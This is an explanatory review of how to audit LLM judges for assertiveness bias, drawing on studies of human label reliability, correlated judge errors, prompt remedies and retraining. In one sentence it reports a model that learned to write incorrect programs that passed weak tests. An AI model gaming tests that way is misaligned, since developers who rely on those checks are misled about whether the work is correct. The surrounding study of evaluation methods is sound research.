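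In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues measured how well human raters agreed with one another about factual errors, using another chance-corrected score called Gwet's AC1. The result was 0.64, which the paper describes as good. But raters can reach such a score while missing many errors, provided they mostly miss the same ones.

### Tests for replacing human raters

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted one did. It allows the model a larger margin when the annotators are experts, because experts cost more. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators.

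That test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduced a version that works when different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. It then compares agreement in the all-human panel with agreement in the mixed panel, using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa that can handle several raters. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples,

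mixed agreement > human agreement − 0.1 × (1 − human agreement).

If human agreement is 0.40, for example, mixed agreement has to stay above 0.34. The test allows a larger drop when people disagree more, so it can also cover subjective tasks.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With the best prompt for each, the models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and whether they passed depended mainly on the dataset. One dataset, a set of photographs to sort into ten categories, also had reliable correct labels. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The average person labelled 94% of the photographs correctly, so this is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, but little evidence that it works on tasks where people miss most of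 the errors.

The researchers also simulated a bias shared by people and models. Each item had four possible labels, and the researchers chose one of the wrong labels in advance as a distractor. The simulated people and models picked the distractor in half of their errors. Models that were noisier than the people passed only 2% of the time, and less noisy models always passed. When only the people had the bias, the less noisy models passed 91% of the time, because they no longer tended to make the same mistakes as the people.

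These results are reassuring only for a mild kind of shared bias. In the simulation, the bias affects which wrong label people and the judge pick, but they still make errors on different items. A yes-or-no question has just one wrong label, so this bias couldn't make their errors coincide more often. Assertiveness bias could make errors coincide more often by leading people and the judge to accept the same false answers, which the simulation didn't cover.

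In the worked example, suppose three raters nearly always report the same 22 errors in the 1,000 assertive answers and miss the same 224. Their agreement is close to 1, so the test allows almost no drop in agreement. Replacing one rater with a perfect judge would cut the panel's agreement to about 0.15, so the perfect judge would fail, while a judge that always gave the raters' usual verdict would pass.

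The outcome is different if the raters miss different errors. If each independently catches 18% of them, human agreement is only about 0.14, and a perfect judge would raise it to about 0.20. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, so it wouldn't apply here. But the comparison shows that careless raters are less of a problem for the test than raters who are all misled by the same thing.

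Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors are a problem for every test that uses human labels as the reference, because a model that repeats people's errors agrees with their labels. A model that passes their test preserves whatever the human labels have in common, which can include a bias.

### Whether human labels should be the standard

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether human labels measure what developers think they do. It draws on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, and looks for the same behaviour in two datasets used to study human feedback. In one, an annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, annotators rated how harmful requests were. In 16.7% of cases, the same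 person's ratings of two requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently were more than 30 points apart.

They argue that if labels like these don't reflect real preferences, matching them has no value, and "high agreement is meaningless" when developers validate a judge against them.

The argument is too strong for labels that are merely random. If people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, no judge would agree with them more than half the time on average. Random errors have a covariance of zero with the judge's errors, so they make a good judge look worse without making a bad one look better. High agreement shows that the labels follow some pattern that the judge can also follow, but that pattern may be something other than quality, such as confident wording.

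Ghafouri and colleagues find that people who rated similar requests less consistently also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. These ratings were about harm, though, and people may be more consistent when judging whether a text contains a factual error. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that consistent labels aren't necessarily valid. A rater who misses the same confident mistake every time would look perfectly reliable when asked to rate it again.

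Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, make a more practical case against testing judges on human labels. Annotators disagree with one another, overlook subtle errors in long answers, and favour answers that confirm their own false beliefs. To measure the disagreement, the researchers had 20 graduate-level annotators compare pairs of answers to 50 questions, with different people seeing each pair in opposite orders. The two verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and for 33.2% when they all came from the same model.

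Those figures mix differences between people with the effect of order, and answers from the same model may often be equally good. The figures show that human labels are noisy when answers are close in quality, not that people are systematically wrong. The claim that annotators miss subtle errors is more relevant to assertiveness, but the experiment didn't test it.

Feng and colleagues propose testing judges without human labels, by checking whether their verdicts are consistent. A consistent judge picks the same answer when the order of a pair is reversed, and prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. Verdicts that contradict each other can't all be right, so an inconsistent judge has made errors. In tests of 13 models, the rate of inconsistency when the order was reversed had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the judges' error rates on RewardBench 2, a labelled benchmark.

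But consistent verdicts can all be wrong. A judge that always chose the more confident answer would pick the same answer in either order and never contradict itself, so it would get a perfect consistency score. The evidence that consistency tracks accuracy also comes from labelled benchmarks, so the method still partly depends on correct labels.

### When human preference is the target

For some tasks, human judgment defines the correct answer. If a developer wants to know which of two poems readers will enjoy more, readers' choices are the right answer. In the agreement formula, *h* is then zero by definition, so agreement and accuracy are the same. Omar and colleagues take this view of tasks such as rating the quality of a response. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many comparisons of answers reflect real preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. They suggest that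 a real preference should be stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and should predict what people actually choose.

Helpfulness is harder to classify, because whether an answer helps often depends on whether it is true. An annotator may choose a confident answer because they like direct writing or because they believe a false claim in it, and the preference label is the same either way. A judge that predicts this choice works as intended in the first case but reproduces a factual mistake in the second.

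Human labels remain useful for finding biases that people don't have. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used them to study whether model judges favour answers from their own model family. Judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from all four. A family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the others.

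The extra support might have reflected real differences in quality that only some judges noticed. To test this, the study added verdicts from two language-technology researchers, who didn't know which model had written each answer, to its statistical analysis. The effect barely changed. The two researchers agreed on only 66.5% of the answer pairs (kappa 0.48), so their labels were far from perfect. But they had no obvious reason to favour a model family whose name they couldn't see, so their mistakes were unlikely to hide the judges' bias.

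The same approach would work for assertiveness only if tone didn't sway the human raters too. Raters with a reliable answer key, like those in EMBER, may be nearly unaffected by tone, but paid raters who check long answers without a key probably aren't.

### Why more judges may not help

Developers sometimes combine several model judges and take a majority vote, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. Suppose that each of nine judges accepts 30% of emphatic false answers. If their mistakes are independent, the majority accepts only about 10% of these answers. If all nine accept the same false answers, the majority still accepts 30%.

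In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far real judges are from independence. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

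The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. For this panel, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

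The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Some items are hard for everyone, which could make the judges' errors correlate, but difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the shortfall in the main analysis. Unanimous verdicts were wrong on 29 of 319 items. The panel also did worse than its best member on two other sets of sentence problems. A test with pairs of chatbot answers gave a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes.

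Kohli found that established methods of combining the judges' votes, including weighting them by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

Other evidence is more favourable to panels. Feng and colleagues found that a panel of three models was usually more consistent than its best member. When they reversed the order of the answers, the rate of conflicting verdicts was 2% to 7% lower for a panel of strong models and 4% to 13% lower for a panel of weaker ones. But a panel can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Kohli also notes that an earlier study in favour of panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on a panel changed 18.5% of its verdicts, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally.

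None of these studies tested whether confident wording misleads several judges at once. Kohli's measure would also miss the errors that matter most here, because it counts a judge as wrong only when the judge disagrees with most of the 100 people. If all nine judges and most of those people made the same mistake, the study would record nine correct verdicts.

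## How to audit a judge when human labels may be biased

Auditors can avoid the errors that people and a judge share by establishing which answers are true before varying the tone. They then measure how often the judge is wrong about the same answers when they are worded to sound doubtful, neutral and sure. Crowdworkers grade the same answers so that auditors can compare their error rates with the judge's, but their grades don't serve as the correct labels.

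### The steps of an audit

The procedure is a cheaper version of the experiment on shared errors proposed above. It estimates average error rates, so it needs many answers but not dozens of people to label each one.

1. Choose questions like those the judge will meet in use, and write one true and one false answer to each. A checker confirms from sources which answer is true and drops any question with a disputed answer. New questions are better than public ones, because a judge may have memorised the answers to a public test.
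2. Write each answer in a hedged, a plain and an assertive version. Use many different markers, so that one odd phrase can't produce the whole effect, and leave out markers that amount to a refusal.
3. Ask two people who don't know which answers are true to compare the versions. They list the claims in each one, confirm that the lists match, and confirm that the assertive version does sound surer.
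4. Have the judge and a group of crowdworkers decide whether each answer contains a factual error, with the same instructions. Each worker sees only one version of any answer, and a mixture of tones across answers.
5. For each tone, report missed errors (the share of false answers that the grader accepted) and false alarms (the share of true answers that the grader marked wrong).

If the judge will compare answers in pairs, the audit should also pair true answers with false ones in every combination of tones. Some pairs should contain two true answers, to show whether the judge uses tone to break ties.

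The third step is easy to get wrong. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models mark down job candidates who hedge. They paired a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 interview questions, and checked by hand that the content matched. But the content differs in the pair about juggling several tasks. The hedged candidate tries to prioritise by urgency and keep track of deadlines, while the confident one uses task-management tools and sets aside time for each project. A model could reasonably give the confident candidate credit for naming a method. Checkers who had to list the claims in each answer would probably have noticed the difference.

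### A worked example

Suppose an audit uses 200 true and 200 false answers, and one crowdworker grades each version. These are invented results:

| Grader and measure | Hedged | Plain | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, missed errors | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| Judge, false alarms | 18% | 8% | 7% |
| Crowd, missed errors | 40% | 50% | 62% |
| Crowd, false alarms | 14% | 10% | 6% |

The tone effect is the rise in missed errors from plain to assertive wording:

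judge: 21 − 15 = 6 points

crowd: 62 − 50 = 12 points

difference: 6 − 12 = −6 points.

The judge's bias toward assertive wording is half as large as the crowd's, but the judge penalizes hedging more. Hedging a true answer raises the judge's false alarms by 10 points and the crowd's by 4. A single score for "robustness to tone" would hide these differences.

The false alarms also show whether confident wording reduced the workers' sensitivity or only shifted their threshold for reporting errors. The usual measure of sensitivity is

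d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of false alarms),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. For the crowd, d′ is 1.28 with plain wording and 1.25 with assertive wording. Their ability to tell the answers apart hardly changed, so nearly all of the effect came from a reluctance to report errors.

These results have wide margins of error. The judge missed 30 errors in plain answers and 42 in assertive ones. If assertive wording made it miss 15 errors that it caught in the plain versions and catch 3 that it missed there, the 95% margin on its 6-point effect is about 4 points. The crowd's margin would be larger, because different workers grade each version. If the workers who saw the assertive versions missed 54 errors that the others caught, and caught 30 that the others missed, the margin on the crowd's 12-point effect is about 9 points. The difference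 between the judge and the crowd is then −6 ± 10 points, so this audit couldn't show that the judge is less biased. With 800 false answers, the margin would shrink to about 5 points, just enough to detect a 6-point difference.

### Where the correct labels come from

An auditor can establish the truth in several ways, and each has weaknesses:

| Source of truth | Cost | Coverage | Bias it could still carry |
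|---|---|---|---|
| Expert checking | High, because someone has to look up every claim | Almost any factual answer, including long ones | Experts may search harder in some tones than others, or share a common misconception |
| Reference answers | Low once the references exist | Mostly short questions with settled answers | References may omit valid answers and don't cover an answer's other claims |
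| Planted errors | Moderate, because someone has to check the original and the error | Long answers on most topics | Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones |
| Machine-checkable tasks | Low per answer once the tests exist | Mainly code and mathematics | Weak tests accept wrong answers |

Expert checking covers the most ground, but the experts should work on plain versions so that tone can't affect how hard they search.

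Grading against a reference is much cheaper than collecting human verdicts, for which Lee and colleagues paid about 20 cents each. But the references need checking too, because some may be mislabelled, as the "Luna" answers in PolyJudge-Uncertain were.

A language model can plant errors easily, but some of its attempts don't work as intended. Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, also had GPT-4o write flawed answers with biasing features to use as training data. GPT-4o then checked whether the original answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the examples. Two people examined 14 of the remaining assertiveness examples and found one whose flawed answer was no worse than the original and two that lacked the intended tone.

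Machine-checkable tasks avoid human judgment when the tests are thorough. Simple tests are not enough, since the model that Wen and colleagues trained wrote incorrect programs that passed them. A judge can also redo a calculation, so a small effect of tone in mathematics may not carry over to history or medicine.

A good audit would combine false answers from at least two sources. Planted errors can supply enough of them to measure a small effect. Experts can also find a smaller set of errors in real chatbot answers, which would show whether the effect is similar there.

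### Correcting many labels with a few expert ones

Developers often have a large set of crowd or judge labels and can afford expert labels for only a small part of it. Suppose that crowdworkers have graded 10,000 assertive answers and reported errors in 5% of them. Experts then check a random 400. The crowd reported errors in 20 of these (also 5%), and the experts find errors in 80 (20%). The corrected error rate for the full set is

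crowd's rate on all answers + (experts' rate − crowd's rate on the sample) = 5% + (20% − 5%) = 20%.

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. It is right on average no matter how biased the crowd is, as long as the experts are right and the sample is random. But inaccurate labels add almost no precision. If 4 of the crowd's 20 reports were false alarms, the 95% margin of error is 3.8 points, compared with 3.9 for the experts' 400 labels alone. If the 10,000 labels came instead from a judge that disagreed with the experts on only 5% of answers, equally often in each direction, the margin would be about 2.2 points, which is as good as tripling the number of expert labels.

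The difference estimator corrects an average, not individual verdicts. The method that Maia Polo and colleagues used to compare people with judges, called Bridge, can also correct individual verdicts, even when a developer can reach the judge only through a paid service. For yes-or-no verdicts, it has three steps. The developer first obtains the judge's probability *p* that an answer is correct, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible replies or by running it many times. The developer then converts *p* into log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression to the answers that people have labelled:

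log-odds that the label is "correct" = a + b × L − c × T.

Here T is 1 for an assertive answer and 0 for a plain one, and *c* measures how much the judge over-credits assertive wording compared with the people who supplied the labels. Finally, the developer applies the formula to the remaining answers. For example, a judge might give an assertive answer an 80% chance of being correct, which is log-odds of 1.39. If *a* is 0 and *b* and *c* are both 1, the correction lowers the log-odds to 0.39, a chance of about 60%.

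Maia Polo and colleagues found that fitting Bridge to a small number of human labels brought their judges closer to human ratings. They argue that judges should be corrected relative to human preferences if the goal is agreement with people. Human preferences are the wrong standard when people share the bias. In the worked example, assertive wording sways the crowd more than the judge, so fitting Bridge to the crowd's labels would raise the judge's scores for assertive answers. An audit should fit Bridge to expert error labels instead.

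Even then, the method assumes that the judge and the experts respond to the same underlying quality, that the labelled answers resemble the rest, and that tone shifts the judge's log-odds by a constant amount. If confident wording misleads the judge only on topics it knows little about, a single value of *c* will correct too little on those topics and too much on others. The statistical guarantees also require a large sample. For a judge that writes out its reasoning first, they also require the number of runs per answer to grow faster than the number of labelled answers, which could be expensive.

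### Changing the prompt

The cheapest remedy is to change the judge's instructions. Lee and colleagues tried two changes on Llama-3-70B. One asked it to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The other added a warning: "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving." The table shows the judge's accuracy when choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer, and the share of GPT-4's correct replies that it accepted when grading one reply at a time with a reference:

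| Prompt | Pairs, both plain | Pairs, correct answer hedged | Change | Single replies, plain | Single replies, hedged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.5% | 72.0% | −16.5 | 94.8% | 91.8% | −3.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.8% | 87.1% | −7.7 | 93.6% | 80.0% | −13.6 |
| Warning | 88.3% | 74.1% | −14.2 | 93.6% | 89.3% | −4.3 |

When the judge compared replies in pairs, the reasoning prompt halved the loss from hedging and the warning prompt reduced it slightly. But when it graded replies singly, both prompts made it reject more of the hedged correct ones, and reasoning more than quadrupled the loss. Reasoning may have given the judge a chance to treat the hedge as a flaw. The paper's conclusion that both prompts made the judge more robust is therefore true only of the pairs. A developer would have to test a prompt in the grading format that the judge will use.

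Kharchenko and colleagues also found that prompts gave uneven results. They were concerned about fairness because research they cite found that women hedge slightly more than men in job interviews (22.1 hedges per 1,000 words against 20.3). Seven open models scored answers from 1 to 5 in 20 confident and 20 hedged interviews of ten questions each. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. These answers are not simply true or false, so the 0.67 gap measures a penalty for hedging and doesn't show whether the models missed errors.

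Telling the models to give equally strong answers the same rating, whether or not they were hedged, reduced the average gap to 0.60. Adding examples and asking the models to explain their scores reduced it to 0.52. But the first prompt widened the gap for one small model, OLMoE, from 0.64 to 0.72, and the second widened it for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

One of the examples also shows how a remedy can go too far. Under it, a judge should give equal ratings to a candidate who had researched the company and learned about its recent expansion, and to one who had done some research and believed they had seen something about an expansion. The second candidate seems to know less, so a judge that followed the example would ignore a real difference in knowledge as well as the difference in tone.

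### Retraining the judge

Kharchenko and colleagues got their largest reduction by fine-tuning the models to score the two versions alike. For the five models they could fine-tune, the average gap fell from 0.55 to 0.23, a drop of about 59%. The paper reports 66% because it compares the gap for these five models after fine-tuning with the original average for all seven.

The training formula penalises differences between a model's scores for the hedged and confident versions, and between its internal representations of them. It also penalises high scores. None of these penalties depends on the answer's quality, so a judge that gave every answer a 1 would satisfy the formula perfectly. The reported results measure the gap between styles, but not whether the fine-tuned models could still tell a strong candidate from a weak one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models scoring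 all answers alike.

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by training judges to choose the better answer. They added GPT-4o's flawed answers to ordinary preference data, so that the judges saw many attractive but worse answers. One, for example, said that 2 plus 2 in a spooky style is "undoubtedly 666". They trained judges that write out verdicts by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct choice, and trained reward models to score the good answer above all the flawed ones. The results cover all the biases that apply to each kind of judge:

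| Judge and training | Bias Sensitivity Rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge, untrained | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 37.1% |
| Same, ordinary data | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 80.4% | 53.4% |
| Same, bias-aware data | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 79.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen reward model, ordinary data | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
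| Same, bias-aware data | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 90.6% | 58.3% |
| Llama reward model, ordinary data | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 89.4% | 60.6% |
| Same, bias-aware data | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 89.9% | 56.6% |

The bias-aware reward models also used a different training formula, but the new data had the larger effect. Adding the data to the Qwen reward model's training set without changing the formula cut the rate from 33.3% to 14.4%.

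Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of judges, was almost the same as with ordinary training. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with clear correct answers, it fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points in all three cases. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, but a remedy that lowers accuracy on such comparisons needs a careful check.

The paper reports assertiveness bias separately only before training, so the effect of training on it is unknown. The improvement across all biases could have come mostly from reductions in others, such as length or position bias.

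### When a remedy goes too far

The accuracy on altered pairs suggests that the bias-aware judges overcorrected. The alterations are meant to favour the worse answer, so an unbiased judge should score about the same before and after them. Yet the trained Qwen judge's accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.4%. The published rates imply that about 8% of its verdicts changed from right to wrong and about 13% from wrong to right. It apparently learned to treat some of the biasing features as signs of a worse answer.

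In the assertiveness part of both the training data and the test, the more assertive answer is always the worse one. A judge could therefore get every altered pair right by choosing the less assertive answer, regardless of content. If developers used such a judge as a reward model, chatbots would learn to hedge true answers for no reason. The test by Yin and colleagues has the same weakness.

Including assertive true answers and hedged false ones in the audit would expose a judge that has overcorrected. Such a judge would raise more false alarms on assertive true answers than on plain ones, and miss more errors in hedged answers. Training data should also contain both kinds of pair in equal numbers. Adding more one-sided corrective data doesn't help. When Zhou and colleagues raised the ratio of altered to ordinary pairs from 1:4 to 1:1, the Qwen judge's Bias Sensitivity Rate rose from 10.8%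 to 11.9%, and its accuracy on RMB, another general test, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

A remedy can also score well against biased labels by making the judge miss the same errors that people miss. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* shows how much the choice of labels can matter, though it concerns biases other than assertiveness. In one of its remedies, the judge reasoned through a list of criteria and graded each pair in both orders, with conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with the human preferences in MT-Bench from 65.0% to 69.5%. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, the same remedy lowered the model's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%.

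Human preferences include many ties, so a remedy that produces more ties can match them better, but on LLMBar a tie is always a mistake. A developer who had used only MT-Bench would have adopted a remedy that made the judge much worse at rejecting attractive wrong answers.

### Making human raters more careful

Better human labels would improve both the training data and the tests. Researchers have tried several ways to get them, but none of the studies covered here compared raters with and without one of these methods while varying the tone.

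Higher pay and more experience don't guarantee careful checking. In Wen and colleagues' study, experienced readers accepted many wrong answers even when offered double pay for correct verdicts. Expertise seems more promising, since experts in Wu and Aji's study marked down major factual errors far more than crowdworkers did. NVIDIA used specialists for some HelpSteer3 labels but didn't test whether they were less sensitive to tone.

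Hosking and colleagues' study partly tests the effect of asking for a separate error check. The priming effect they reported suggests that an error list makes raters give more weight to the errors they notice. But raters with the list still missed most of the factual errors in assertive texts, and the list doesn't supply the facts needed to notice those errors.

Looking up sources addresses that problem directly. Hosking and colleagues' raters were told to check facts online but had little time to do it. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, confidence didn't sway the participants who paid to check the advice, but they may have been more sceptical from the start. EMBER's raters were given the correct answer and showed no clear response to tone, but the study had no comparison group without the answer.

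A trial could randomly assign raters to the ordinary form, a separate error list, or a form that requires a link and a supporting passage for each important claim. Each group would then take the audit described above. If requiring sources reduced missed errors equally in plain and assertive answers, the raters would have become more careful but no less biased. If it also closed the gap in missed errors between the two tones, the more expensive labels would protect against assertiveness bias too.
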